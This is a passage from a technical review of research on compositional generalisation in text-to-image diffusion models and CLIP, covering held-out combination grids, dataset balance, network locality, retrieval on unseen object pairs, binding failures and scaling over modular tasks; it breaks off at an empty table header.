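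As in the classifier experiments, the test set changes with the training set, growing from 10 pairs when one diagonal is missing to 80 when eight are. In colour attribution, the first diagonal contains the ten pairs in which the sphere and the cube have the same colour. When only this diagonal is missing, every test picture requires two objects of the same colour, and the training set has no such pictures. The later tests also include pairs with different colours, so part of the change in accuracy may come from the change in the mix of pairs.

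Jeong and colleagues repeated the test with more realistic objects of ten kinds, including bicycles, couches, dogs and laptops. The camera distance varied, and objects often hid parts of each other. Accuracy stayed high on seen pairs but fell rapidly on unseen ones as the researchers left more diagonals out of training. The models often drew only one object, or the wrong second object.

In this grid, however, "bicycle, couch" and "couch, bicycle" are different cells. With three or five diagonals removed, every missing pair of different objects is still in the training set in the opposite order. If the order makes no difference to the picture, the only new pairs are those of two identical objects, such as two laptops. A model that still failed on the missing pairs of different objects would have tied each object to its place in the request. Only the test with eight missing diagonals includes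 different objects that never appear together in either order.

### Why more images helped

In all three tasks, accuracy on unseen pairs rose with the number of training images at every level of coverage. This complicates the argument for diversity over scale, because more images of the same combinations had helped little or not at all in the volume test on classifiers and the fixed-budget test on single shapes.

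For colour attribution and spatial relations, the models were already accurate on seen pairs with 10,000 images, so the additional images must have helped them combine concepts. For counting, accuracy on seen pairs also rose, so part of the gain on unseen pairs probably comes from better counting in general. Jeong and colleagues describe the gains as limited because larger datasets did not prevent the decline at low coverage.

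The classifier test was poorly suited to detecting such gains because it completely confounded the two concepts. It also started with 2,500 images per combination, whereas the smallest MOSAIC sets have between 100 and 500. Extra images may help only up to some number.

The extra images also differ in content. Sethi and colleagues' pictures of a red triangle were nearly identical, but each new MOSAIC picture of a red sphere and a blue cube puts them in new places. The grid records only the colours, so these pictures count as more samples of the same combination. If position were a third concept, many of them would be new combinations. On this view, part of the apparent effect of scale comes from diversity in position, which is unlabelled.

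Memorisation could also play a part. A generator can lower its training loss by memorising whole pictures, but this doesn't help it generate a pair it has never seen. With the standard settings, training takes about 4,000 passes through a set of 10,000 images but only about 400 through a set of 100,000. The researchers kept the version of each model with the best validation accuracy, which should limit the effect of memorisation. An experiment could separate the explanations by fixing the positions of the objects and then adding images. If accuracy on unseen pairs still rose, new arrangements couldn't be the reason.

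### Which objects appear in which position

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) focus on position in an earlier study of relations between objects, *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation*. They argue that coverage is a bad guide to how well a model will learn a relation such as "on top of", because a dataset can include a large share of the possible pairs and still never show a cup on top of anything.

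They propose two other measures. *Completeness* is the share of concepts that appear at least once in a given position, averaged over the positions. *Balance* describes how evenly each concept is spread over the positions. If a cup is on top in a fraction p of its pictures, its balance is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 for an even split, about 0.47 for nine in ten, and 0 if the cup is always in the same position. The balance of a dataset is the average over its concepts, with more weight on the common ones.

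Both measures have a visual version, based on positions in the picture, and a linguistic version, based on subject and object in the caption. In "a cup is at the bottom of a book", for example, the cup is the subject of the caption but appears at the bottom of the picture.

Chang and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter diffusion models on pictures of two icons, one above the other, using 30 to 90 different icons. They then tested the models on the pairs missing from training. When the training set was visually incomplete, accuracy never reached 100%, and with few icons it levelled off below 50%. When the set was complete and balanced, every model reached 100%, even though these sets had deliberately low coverage. Accuracy was lower with complete but unbalanced sets, mainly when there were few icons. Linguistic skew mostly just delayed learning.

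If the possible scenes are arranged in a grid, with the top icon along one side and the bottom icon along the other, an incomplete dataset is missing whole rows or columns. An icon that never appears on top is then an unseen value of the concept "top icon", even though the training images include it at the bottom. The failures are therefore more like those on unseen values in other experiments than those on unseen pairings. They also show that the models did not learn an icon's appearance independently of its position.

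More icons improved accuracy in every condition, just as more values per concept helped the classifiers, and the reason is equally unclear.

The second experiment used photographs showing one of 15 objects to the left or right of another. Coverage was roughly the same in every training set, but visual completeness and balance varied.

| Completeness of the two positions | Balance | Coverage | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
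|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 50% | 0.63 | 47% | 18.8% |
| 80% and 73% | 0.77 | 50% | 19.5% |
| 87% and 87% | 0.75 | 49% | 25.9% |
| 100% and 100% | 0.73 | 44% | 10.2% |
| 100% and 100% | 0.88 | 49% | 28.5% |
| 100% and 100% | 1.00 | 48% | 48.6% |

The best dataset was complete and perfectly balanced, but completeness can't be the whole explanation, because the worst dataset was also complete and few of the other results in the table follow a clear pattern. The worst dataset had the lowest coverage and fairly low balance. The researchers built all the training sets from only 308 photographs, so small differences in the results mean little. In a sample of generated pictures, only 13.8% were correct. The most common error, found in 41.9% of the sample, was showing the right objects in swapped positions.

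Ordinary photographs are far from balanced. In Flickr30k, a dataset of captioned photographs, Chang and colleagues found 3,003 concepts in captions that describe one thing above or below another. They then dropped concepts until the remaining set was complete, which left 872 concepts with a visual balance of 0.38.

### Limits of the network

The data may not be the main problem if the network can't represent what the data show. Chang and colleagues' first experiments failed unexpectedly until they added *positional embeddings*, the numbers that give a network the location of each patch of the picture. Most open-source diffusion code leaves these out. Without them, models trained on 30 icons did worse on every dataset, and some could not fit even a complete and balanced training set.

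The text encoder, which turns a prompt into vectors, can also lose information. Chang and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict from these vectors whether a noun in a caption referred to the top or bottom object. On new nouns, accuracy was about 74% with CLIP's text encoder and between 93% and nearly 100% with two versions of T5, a language model. Diffusion models learned more slowly with CLIP than with T5.

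Jeong and colleagues replaced their labels with sentences encoded by CLIP, and accuracy on unseen pairs improved noticeably. An encoder trained separately on the labels did about as well. Accuracy still fell as more pairs were missing from training, so the decline isn't limited to models that take labels, and a better encoder doesn't remove it.

Counting improved greatly in a simpler, grid version of the task, where spheres could appear only in ten fixed sectors. The sectors filled up in order, so three spheres always occupied the first three. In a more realistic version with cars, textured backgrounds and text prompts, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 99.2% with 10,000 images and from 87.2% to 99.8% with 100,000.

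The grid changes the training pictures rather than the network, and it turns counting into drawing one of ten nearly fixed layouts. Jeong and colleagues take the result as a sign that models need a built-in bias about space, but it is better evidence that counting is hard when objects can be arranged freely. The grid also did not solve the problem of unseen pairs. Accuracy on counts and directions rose modestly, but accuracy on colours fell once about half of the pairs were missing, and joint accuracy ended up about the same.

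Bradley provides more direct evidence about the network, using models that draw objects at requested locations. The models were trained on the same pictures and used the same kind of U-Net, but received the locations in different ways. Each number below is the most objects a model could draw. The model succeeded at least sometimes at that number and at every smaller one.

| How the model received the locations | Trained on 1 object | Trained on 1–3 | Trained on 1–5 |
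|---|---|---|---|
| Map showing every object | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| List of every object's coordinates | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Map showing one object, chosen at random | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Same one-object map, with a local network | 5 | 9 | 10 |

The first two kinds of model were trained with the same information about the same scenes, which had up to three objects. One could then draw seven objects, but the other could draw only three. What a model can combine therefore depends on more than its training data.

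Bradley's explanation is *locality*. At each step, a diffusion model calculates a score, the direction in which to change every pixel. The score is local if each pixel's change depends only on nearby pixels and on the requests that concern that part of the picture. Suppose that each request controls its own separate region. The probability of a picture x with two requested objects is then

p(x | request 1, request 2) = p × p(region 1 | request 1) × p(region 2 | request 2)

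Bradley proved that a distribution has this form if and only if its score is local in the corresponding way. A model that learns such a score can handle a new set of locations because it treats each region as it did in training.

The model that reached seven objects had local scores, and the two less successful kinds did not. To test whether locality was the cause, Bradley built it into the weakest model's network and trained that model on the same data. This raised the model's limit from two objects to nine. For the model with the list, the same change raised the limit from three to nine.

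This is a stronger test than a correlation, but the remedy was tested on a task that suits it, because the requests state where each object belongs. A prompt such as "six skateboards" gives no locations, and a style such as watercolour affects the whole picture. Bradley found that in SDXL, a large text-to-image model, each word of a prompt influenced all parts of the picture about equally. Given a prompt for a dog, a horse and a cat from left to right, the model rarely put all three in the right places. In *Learning to Generate Multiple Objects from Dense and Occluded Layouts*, Ngo, Ngo and colleagues (2026) likewise attribute wrong counts in crowded scenes to a network that mixes up overlapping objects. They use the layout to keep the objects apart.

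Training data still mattered in Bradley's experiments. With the full map, a model trained on single objects could draw only one, but training on up to three objects allowed it to draw up to seven. The local network needed less variety and could draw five objects after training on only one at a time.

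## CLIP tested on combinations missing from its training data

Most of the experiments in the previous sections used small training sets built by researchers, but CLIP models trained on ordinary web data gave quite different results. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested these models on photographs of objects that had never appeared together in the training data. The models matched the photographs with their captions almost as reliably as they matched photographs of familiar combinations. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that a model needs to see more combinations.

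### Matching photographs and captions

The test photographs came from two standard collections of captioned images, Flickr-1K and COCO-5K, with about 1,000 and 5,000 images. In text-to-image retrieval, the model receives a caption and ranks all the images by how well they match it. In image-to-text retrieval, it ranks the captions for a given image. The main measure, Recall@10, is the share of queries for which a correct match ranks in the top ten. A random ranking of 1,000 images would put the correct one in the top ten 1% of the time.

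To find the unseen combinations, the researchers used 945 nouns that Udandarao and colleagues collected from the captions of the two test sets. They also used the same counting method, which counts an object only if it is both named in the caption and tagged in the image. A test example was an unseen combination if each of its objects appeared somewhere in the training data but no training example contained all of them.

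They applied this filter separately for each training dataset. The eleven models were trained on between 3 million examples (CC-3M) and 400 million (LAION-400M), and one of them was trained only on synthetic images. Unseen combinations made up 17–44% of the text queries and 89–98% of the image queries, and the share was generally smaller for larger training sets. Recall@10 was about the same for seen and unseen combinations in text queries, and slightly lower for unseen combinations in image queries.

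Wiedemer and colleagues then tried to predict each success from how often the objects occurred individually. They averaged the frequencies of the n objects in a query with a geometric mean:

f_avg = (f₁ × f₂ × ... × f_n)^(1/n)

They chose the geometric mean because they assumed the model handles each object independently. A simple search engine could find a dog on a sofa by first finding images with dogs and then keeping those with sofas. Its chance of success is the product of the two steps' chances, so one poorly learned object is enough to spoil the search. Similarly, one rare object sharply lowers the geometric mean. If two objects have frequencies of 10 and 100,000, their geometric mean is 1,000, while their ordinary mean is 50,005.

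Recall rose with this average for both seen and unseen combinations. The relation was roughly linear but flattened for the best models as their recall approached 100%. It also held for the model trained on synthetic images. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns each object independently of the objects around it and can recombine them.

### How new the combinations were

Many of the unseen combinations were only partly new. A photograph of five objects counts as unseen if no training example contains all five, even if each of the ten pairs is common. Photographs also show background objects that captions leave out, so this rule probably explains why nearly all the image queries passed the filter. Combinations that share this much with training images should be among the easiest, as they were in Camposampiero and colleagues' experiments. Wiedemer and colleagues leave the effect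 of partial overlap as an open question.

The filter can also miss real co-occurrences, because it counts an object only if the object appears in both the caption and the tags. If each object in a training image had a 30% chance of meeting both conditions, independently of the others, the filter would detect 9% of the images that show a given pair, but only 0.24% of those that show a given set of five. Some of the "unseen" combinations may therefore have appeared in many training images.

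The seen and unseen groups also contain different queries, which may not be equally hard. A query for an unusual combination is more distinctive, which can make the right photograph easier to find. If only one photograph in the collection shows a banana and a saxophone, few others will closely match a query for both. This advantage could hide any difficulty CLIP has with new combinations.

Even if every tested combination had been new, each object would still have appeared with many other objects in the training data. A common noun in CC-3M probably appears with far more than six of the other 944 nouns, and six partners per value were enough for every combination in Sethi and colleagues' experiments with shapes and colours. CLIP's success therefore contradicts the claim that a model fails whenever a combination is missing from its training data, but not the claim that it needs varied combinations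 to learn from. The correlation with frequency doesn't show whether variety is needed, because more frequent objects also tend to have more partners.

### Balancing objects or covering combinations

Wiedemer and colleagues advise people who build datasets to balance how often each object occurs. In their formula, doubling the frequency of either object in a pair multiplies the geometric mean of their frequencies by √2. Doubling takes 10 more images for an object with 10 examples but 100,000 more for one with 100,000, so adding images of the rarer object would be more efficient.

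A dataset can contain every object equally often and still pair each one with only one other concept. On the web, balancing objects would often add new combinations, since new photographs of a rare object are likely to include new surroundings. But a hundred near-identical photographs of a wormsnake on dead leaves would raise the object's frequency without varying its surroundings. Wiedemer and colleagues did not train a model on a balanced dataset, so their advice rests on the correlation.

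### Recognising two objects versus binding

*Binding* means connecting each property to the object it belongs to, and a model can often find the right photograph without doing this. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026), Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh distinguish between recognising concepts and recognising objects in models like CLIP, and binding requires both. For a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, the model recognises the concepts if "red" and "blue" match the picture better than any absent colour, and "cube" and "sphere" match it better than any absent shape. It recognises the objects only if "red cube" and "blue sphere" also match better than every absent combination, including "red sphere" and "blue cube".

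Purely additive representations of the captions can't meet the second condition. If all four captions have vectors of the same length, then, for any picture,

score(red cube) + score(blue sphere) = score(red sphere) + score(blue cube)

because each side contains each colour and each shape once. The two correct captions can't both score higher than the two wrong ones. The structure that lets a model learn single objects from a few combinations is therefore not enough for scenes with two objects.

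Standard retrieval tests rarely expose this weakness. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022), Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues removed word-order information from captions, for example by shuffling all the words. Models still scored high on the COCO and Flickr collections that Wiedemer and colleagues later used. Wiedemer and colleagues' scores are therefore evidence that CLIP can recognise a new combination of objects, but not that it can tell who is doing what or which object is red. They expect their result to extend to attributes in pictures of one object, but perhaps not to matching attributes with objects in pictures of several.

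Lewis, Nayak and colleagues found a similar divide in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2022). CLIP did well on single phrases such as "red cube", and better than several models designed to combine word meanings explicitly. None of the models did better than chance on the tests that required binding.

Retrieval tests are more informative when the wrong answers are harder to rule out. In *CREPE*, Ma, Hong and colleagues had models choose the correct caption for part of a photograph from a short list. Some wrong captions changed a single element, such as "a grill underneath the porch" instead of "a grill on top of the porch". In the unseen group, the training captions contained every word of the correct caption but lacked at least one of its word combinations, such as "black" with "dog".

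For models trained on CC-12M and YFCC-15M, the share of correct first choices was 1–5% lower in the unseen group than in the seen group. The drop reached 7.9% for models trained on LAION-400M, or 9.4% when all the wrong captions differed from the correct one by a single element. There was little or no drop when the wrong captions were longer and easier to rule out, such as "a blue car and a pink toy" for a pink car.

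The larger drop for LAION-400M doesn't show that more data makes generalisation worse. The models trained on it were more accurate overall, so they had more accuracy to lose. A combination missing from 400 million captions is also likely to be stranger than one missing from 12 million. Rarer words may explain part of the drop too, because Ma and colleagues did not match the two groups by word frequency.

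In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues studied the benchmark ARO VG-A, in which the wrong caption swaps the attributes of two objects. Using COCO captions as a stand-in for training data, they found 79.8% of the attribute-object combinations from the correct captions there, compared with 41.8% of those from the swapped captions. A model could therefore often choose correctly by preferring the more familiar phrase. Only 1.2% of the examples had no combination in common with COCO. When Peng and colleagues restricted the test to examples where either all or none of the combinations were familiar, the ranking of the models changed. In a separate synthetic test, the accuracy of all nine versions of CLIP fell steadily from fully seen to fully unseen combinations.

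Models can learn to match concepts to the right objects in new combinations, but they seem to need training data that covers a large share of the possible combinations. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh trained pairs of networks like CLIP's from scratch on scenes of up to two objects, described with symbols instead of pictures. They then tested the networks on scenes made only of objects held out of training. The wrong answer options swapped attribute values between the two objects, so a network could not choose correctly just by recognising the concepts.

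Concept recognition generalised early, but object recognition took much longer. With 400 possible objects, it became accurate only when training included about half of them. With 2,500 possible objects, about 30% was enough. With 125,000 objects, accuracy was below chance at 30% coverage and nearly perfect at 40%.

The two larger sets required a smaller percentage of the possible objects than the smallest set did, but the number required rose from 200 of 400 (50%) to 750 of 2,500 (30%) and 50,000 of 125,000 (40%). If the two smaller sets are square grids, with 20 and 50 values per concept, each value had to be paired with about 10 values of the other concept in the first set and 15 in the second. That is more than the six pairings that were enough for Sethi and colleagues' single objects, though the models and tasks are too different for a close comparison.

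### Rare pairs of common words

In Qu and Xie's test, CLIP was 14 points less accurate on objects in the most unusual word pairs than on those in the most usual ones, as measured by pointwise mutual information (PMI). When they instead averaged the PMI over all word pairs in each image's description, the gap grew to 18 points. In one example, CLIP correctly labelled a music speaker with a cable wrapped around it but called a speaker with melting butter on it a joystick.

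Rare words are unlikely to explain this gap. We expect two rare words never to share a caption, so the lack of shared captions barely lowers their PMI. The lowest PMI values can only occur when both words are common. Since CLIP tends to recognise common concepts better, differences in word frequency should have made the gap smaller.

Familiar combinations may help the model guess, so the gap alone doesn't measure how much unusual combinations hurt its accuracy. A yellow shape on a breakfast table is likely to be a banana, so a model could guess correctly even if it can't recognize the shape well. Qu and Xie found signs of such guessing in LLaVA, the question-answering model built on CLIP. When the correct answer was "yes", LLaVA said "yes" more often if the words in the question usually occur together.

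These results are compatible with those of Wiedemer and colleagues. A pair of objects can be missing from the training data because both objects are rare, even if the combination is not unusual, and the retrieval test would still count it as unseen. Qu and Xie also required CLIP to choose the right label from 1,000 classes, whereas a retrieval query succeeded if any of the top ten results was a correct match.

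Qu and Xie also tested whether training on new pairs would help. They trained CLIP further on ImageNet photographs with small pictures of other objects pasted in at random places. On new photographs edited the same way, the gap between usual and unusual pairs fell from 10 points to 1. But on fully generated images, this training was hardly better than training on unedited photographs. The model may have just learned to ignore pasted objects, so covering more pairs artificially doesn't necessarily teach a model to handle them in other pictures.

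A test with single objects provides more evidence that scale helps. Abbasi, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2024), in *Deciphering the Role of Representation Disentanglement*, paired 140 adjectives with the 1,000 ImageNet classes and generated images for all 140,000 combinations. People removed the images that didn't show the requested object and attribute. The researchers then removed every combination whose adjective and class name appeared in the same caption in LAION or three other sources of training data, even if the adjective described something else. After a search for similar training images, about 60,000 images of 23,000 combinations remained.

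CLIP models trained on larger datasets were generally more accurate on these combinations, but data quality also mattered. A model trained on a filtered version of CommonPool-XL, a large web dataset, was more accurate than one trained on the full version, even though the full version had 7 billion more images. The filter removed images that matched their captions poorly. The result is evidence against adding images indiscriminately, but it doesn't show that the smaller dataset had more varied combinations.

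Abbasi and colleagues did not control for how often the individual words occurred. Larger datasets contain more examples of each attribute and object, and also pair each one with more partners, so either difference could explain the better results.

### CLIP trained on chosen mixtures of styles

Comparing existing models can't separate these explanations, because their datasets differ in too many ways. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues therefore trained their own CLIP models on controlled mixtures of data. The two concepts they combined were the object's class and the image's *domain*, or visual style (photograph, clip art, infographic, painting, quick doodle or sketch).

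The test always used the same 15 classes, including banana, penguin and saxophone, in one of the five styles other than photographs. The models had to choose among 345 classes. For sketches, the training sets were:

- *Photographs only*: photographs of all 345 classes.
- *No sketches*: all classes in every style except sketches.
- *Low diversity*: photographs of all classes, plus sketches of the other 330.
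- *High diversity*: all classes in every other style, plus sketches of the other 330.

Only the last two test compositional generalisation as defined here, because the first two have few or no sketches. The photographs came from a web dataset that may include a few other kinds of picture. For each test style, the researchers kept the datasets similar in size, so adding styles meant fewer images of each combination. They also trained models on the high-diversity mixture with the missing combinations included, to show what was achievable.

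| Training set | Clip art | Infographic | Painting | Doodle | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 20.3% | 11.8% | 34.1% | 0.8% | 19.5% |
| Test style left out | 27.4% | 13.6% | 33.8% | 4.8% | 30.1% |
| Low diversity | 17.1% | 10.8% | 31.4% | 2.0% | 19.2% |
| High diversity | 27.6% | 12.7% | 34.6% | 1.7% | 28.1% |
| High diversity, nothing missing | 36.6% | 18.8% | 41.8% | 51.5% | 44.3% |

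Kempf and colleagues call diverse styles a prerequisite for generalisation. The evidence is clearest for clip art and sketches, where going from low to high diversity raised accuracy by about 10 and 9 points respectively. The gains were much smaller for infographics and paintings, and there was no gain for doodles. Adding the styles one at a time showed that which styles were added mattered more than how many. Adding clip art and paintings improved accuracy on sketches a lot, while adding infographics and doodles improved it little or slightly reduced it.

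Coverage would have been a very poor predictor here. The low-diversity set for sketches contains 675 of the 690 combinations of two styles and 345 classes, or 98%. It includes every class as a photograph and most classes as sketches, which is enough to determine the missing combinations if representations are additive. But each of the 15 test classes appears in only one style, photographs. In the high-diversity set, each appears in five, but coverage rises only from 98% to 99%. The results for clip art and sketches fit the idea that a model needs to see each class in several styles to learn what stays the same across them.

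When no combinations were missing from training, though, the high-diversity models were less accurate than the low-diversity ones in all five styles. On sketches, for example, their accuracy was 44.3%, compared with 50.3% for the low-diversity models. Madan and colleagues found the same trade-off with cars and viewpoints.

### Why seeing some sketches can be worse than seeing none

Training on some classes in a style did not consistently help models recognise the other classes in that style. For sketches, this meant training on 330 classes and testing on the other 15. In four of the five styles, the low-diversity models did worse than models trained only on photographs. In three of the five, the high-diversity models did worse than models that never saw the test style. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so they don't firmly establish that seeing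 some classes in the test style did harm.

Kempf and colleagues suspected that models were learning a shortcut. If every sketch in training belongs to one of 330 classes, a model can learn that sketches never show anything outside those classes, such as penguins or bananas. The same misleading clue lowered digit recognition below chance in the classifier experiments with three values.

To test this, they replaced the training sketches with sketches of classes that were not among the possible answers. Accuracy on the 15 test classes rose from 19.2% to 27.1% with low diversity and from 28.1% to 36.9% with high diversity. The high-diversity gain closed more than half of the gap to the model trained with no combinations missing. The new sketches came from a different dataset with different classes, which might also have helped. But when they trained on both kinds of sketches and gradually removed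 the competing classes, accuracy rose almost steadily, so the shortcut is probably a large part of the explanation. Ordinary classifiers showed the same effect.

In practice, dataset builders cannot ensure that their sketches show only things users will never ask about, so adding a new style for some classes may make the model worse at recognising other classes in that style.

Doodles were an extreme case. The high-diversity model recognised 50.7% of doodles from the classes it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% from the others. Accuracy on those other classes fell to 0.7% when the captions only used words such as "image" or "picture", so captions that named the style were not the cause. Doodles of a class also shared fewer of the network's important neurons with other pictures of that class than the other styles did. Kempf and colleagues conclude that a model must process different styles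 in similar ways to generalise between them. Madan and colleagues' category neurons, which responded to a car from every viewpoint, suggested something similar, though both findings are correlations.

These patterns may change with larger datasets, since most of the experiments used a base of only about half a million captioned images. When the base was CC12M, with roughly 10 million images, the high-diversity models did slightly better than those that had seen no extra images in the test style (51.7% against 51.2% for sketches). Kempf and colleagues attribute this to the many sketches and clip art images already in CC12M. The low-diversity model still did worse than the one trained on the base data and photographs (41.7% against 48.3%).

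Using the larger base dataset also raised accuracy more than any change in the mixture of styles. The model trained on CC12M and photographs recognised 48.3% of the test sketches, while the best of the four mixtures with the smaller base reached 31.8%. This doesn't show that scale alone raised accuracy, because the larger dataset also contained more kinds of pictures, possibly including sketches of the test classes.

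Kempf and colleagues also tested how much direct examples help by gradually adding images of the missing combinations while keeping the total number of images fixed. Except on doodles, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number added, with no sign that a few examples were enough. The models reached their best accuracy only when the training data included all the available images.

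## Networks that learned to combine as the number of training tasks grew

Two papers posted on 9 July 2025 agree more than their titles suggest, because "more data" means something different in each. Uselis and colleagues presented evidence for diversity over scale, while *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, by Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. Redhardt and colleagues softened their title to *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* for the NeurIPS conference later that year, but their abstract still claimed that "simply scaling data and model size" works, as long as training covers enough of the possible tasks.

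### Tasks made of summed parts

The main experiments use no pictures. Each task is to imitate a small target network that turns 16 input numbers into 16 output numbers. The experimenters build the targets from a stock of M weight matrices, which they call modules. For each target they pick up to K modules, multiply each by a weight between 0.5 and 1, and add them together:

W = z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + ... + z_MΘ_M
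output = Ω ReLU(W × input)

Here Θ₁ is the first module and z₁ is its weight, which is zero if the module isn't picked. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is another matrix that is the same for every target.

Each module corresponds to a concept value, and a selection of modules corresponds to a combination. The learner is an ordinary fully connected network, usually with four layers of 1,024 neurons, that receives the input numbers and the list of weights. After training on the sum of modules 1, 2 and 3 and the sum of modules 3, 4 and 5, it might be tested on the sum of modules 1, 3 and 5. The score is R², which is 1 if the learner reproduces the target's outputs exactly.

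This task is easier than recognising a blue cube in one respect, because the list of weights identifies the modules. The learner is like an image generator that receives labels, rather than a classifier that has to find them in a picture. The target also adds its modules together, much as an additive representation adds concept values, but its outputs don't add up because of the ReLU step.

### More tasks and larger networks

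Redhardt and colleagues increased the number of training tasks by adding modules, using more modules per task, or holding out a smaller share of the tasks. The learner's score on unseen tasks rose in all three cases. The number of training tasks needed to reach an R² above 0.95 grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks, in tests with up to about 25 modules and four to six modules per task.

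The pattern also held for targets with three hidden layers, though these were harder to learn. Transformers needed fewer training tasks than fully connected networks. The same pattern appeared in a grid world from *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally* (Schug and colleagues, 2023), where the learner has to choose the best actions for a mixture of preferences.

Larger learners also did better on unseen tasks, provided that there were enough training tasks. That isn't obvious, since a larger network can also memorise more. The researchers offer a theorem as part of the explanation. For any error ε, some fully connected network imitates every target to within ε, and the number of neurons it needs is of the order

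M + 1/√ε

The proof constructs the network. Its first layer calculates the summed matrix W, using a number of neurons proportional to M. The next layers multiply the entries of W by the inputs. A ReLU network can't multiply exactly, but it can approximate a square with short straight segments, and a product is a difference of squares: xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]/4. With n segments between 0 and 1, the error in the square is at most 1/(4n²), so the number of segments has to grow only as 1/√ε. The remaining layers add up the products and apply the target's own last steps.

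A network that memorised every task would need far more neurons. Doubling the number of modules, M, from 16 to 32 raises the number of ways to choose six of them from 8,008 to 906,192, a factor of 113. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that networks find the general solution because training tends to favour simple solutions, and memorising becomes relatively more complex as the number of tasks grows.

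They acknowledge that nobody has shown when training is guaranteed to find this solution. The existence of a solution is only weak evidence that training will find it. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's addition task, a correct solution was also available, but training still produced answers that were too small. The theorem is also about the number of neurons, not the number of training tasks, so it doesn't predict how much coverage a learner needs.

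### Two meanings of more data

Redhardt and colleagues scale the data by adding distinct combinations. A program draws new random inputs throughout training, so there is no fixed dataset. In the toy grid of colours and shapes, adding combinations corresponds to adding red cones and green cubes rather than rendering the existing combinations in more rotations. In their volume test, Uselis and colleagues instead kept the same combinations and added images.

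The paper's experiments support the case for coverage, even though its title favors scale. Networks trained on too few tasks did badly even though they could draw new inputs for each task throughout training. The paper also shows that a network can learn to combine concepts without a special design, and that a larger network can do it better.

The learners also did well with much lower coverage than the image classifiers did. Redhardt and colleagues held out 99% or more of the tasks in some tests, whereas the classifiers usually needed more than 75% coverage to do well. But the coverage figures aren't directly comparable. If every task used exactly six of 32 modules, a random 1% of the possible selections would still include about 9,000 of them, ignoring the weights.

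| | Number possible | Average number of training tasks containing each |
|---|---|---|
| single modules | 32 | 1,699 |
| pairs of modules | 496 | 274 |
| groups of three | 4,960 | 37 |
| groups of four | 35,960 | 3.8 |
| full selections of six | 906,192 | 0.01 |

Every module has almost certainly appeared with each of the 31 others. About four in five unseen selections differ from some training selection in only one module. On a 100-by-100 grid of two concepts, by contrast, 1% coverage pairs each value with one partner on average.

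This may be why more modules per task helped. A task with six modules contains 15 pairs, while a task with two contains only one. But the learner can't succeed just by copying the most similar training task, because one of the six matrices in the sum would still be wrong. The comparison suggests the number of partners per value is a better guide than coverage when combinations have many parts, but Redhardt and colleagues did not vary the two separately.

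### Missing, separated and rare modules

Adding tasks doesn't help if they are the wrong ones. With 16 modules and up to three per task, Redhardt and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the training tasks. As a baseline they used random or balanced sets that were connected and contained every module. They then built four kinds of skewed set:

- *A missing module*: no training task contained one particular module.
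- *Two separate groups*: no training task mixed modules from both groups.
- *Popular modules*: every training task contained at least one of a few popular modules.
- *Unpopular modules*: training contained every task without an unpopular module, but usually only one task with each unpopular module.

Scores on unseen tasks fell when the training tasks left out a module, because the learner had no way to find out what that module does. Scores also fell when the training tasks formed two separate groups. In that case, different sets of modules can fit the training tasks equally well, as in the two-block grid of colours and shapes.

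Popular modules did no harm. On a two-concept grid, a training set with popular modules would consist of a few full rows and columns, like the L-shaped layout. Unpopular modules caused a noticeable drop in performance. Redhardt and colleagues conclude that imbalance is harmful when it leaves some modules underrepresented, not merely because others are common. They argue that a network can easily memorise a module that occurs in only a handful of tasks without learning how it combines with others.

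The last test is harsher than it may look because every task in it contains at least one unpopular module. Training already includes all the tasks without one. The learner has usually seen that module in only one selection, with at most two partners. It has probably also seen the module in far fewer training examples, so the drop could be due to too few partners, too few examples, or both. Showing that one selection more often would help separate these explanations. If the score stayed low, the lack of partners would be the likelier cause.

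### Reading concepts inside a network

Redhardt and colleagues also looked at how successful learners represent the modules. They trained a linear decoder, which takes a weighted sum of a layer's activations, to recover the list of weights z on the training tasks, then tested it on the unseen ones.

The first row of the table shows the usual setup, in which the learner receives the list itself. The other rows replace the list with a different description of the same task. All numbers are R² for tasks with up to three of 16 modules.

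| Description of the task | Decoded from the description | Decoded from the third layer | Learner's score on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| list of weights | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| rotated list | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| sentence naming the modules | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| list scrambled by an invertible network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| list with shuffled intervals | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| examples of the target's inputs and outputs | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

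In the last row, the decoder gets nothing useful from the description, but it recovers most of the list from the learner's third layer. The learner must have inferred the modules from the examples and stored them in a form that a weighted sum can recover.

Decoding also worked better in learners that generalised better. Across model sizes, the decoder's score explained between 84% and 93% of the variation in generalisation, depending on the type of description. Even when given a plain list of concepts, some learners failed on unseen tasks, and in those learners the information had become harder to decode in the deeper layers.

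The researchers also prove a related theorem that if a model solves almost every task, and the tasks are different enough from one another, then some decoder can recover the modules from the description that the model received. The theorem covers less than the experiments, because the decoder need not be linear and the theorem doesn't concern the model's inner layers.

They then applied the method to four released image generators, using 27 families of prompts. One family was "A {animal} with {food} as eyes wearing {clothing}", with ten options for each slot. Others asked for three stacked animals, a container inside another container, or an exact number of objects. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that can answer questions about pictures, named the concepts in each result, and a picture counted as correct only if every answer matched the prompt.

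The researchers also used linear classifiers to identify the requested concepts from the generator's activations. They avoided layers that receive the text directly, because identifying the concepts there would be trivial. For each generator, they compared how well the classifiers identified the concepts in each family of prompts with how often the pictures were correct.

| Image generator | Share of variation in success explained by readability |
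|---|---|
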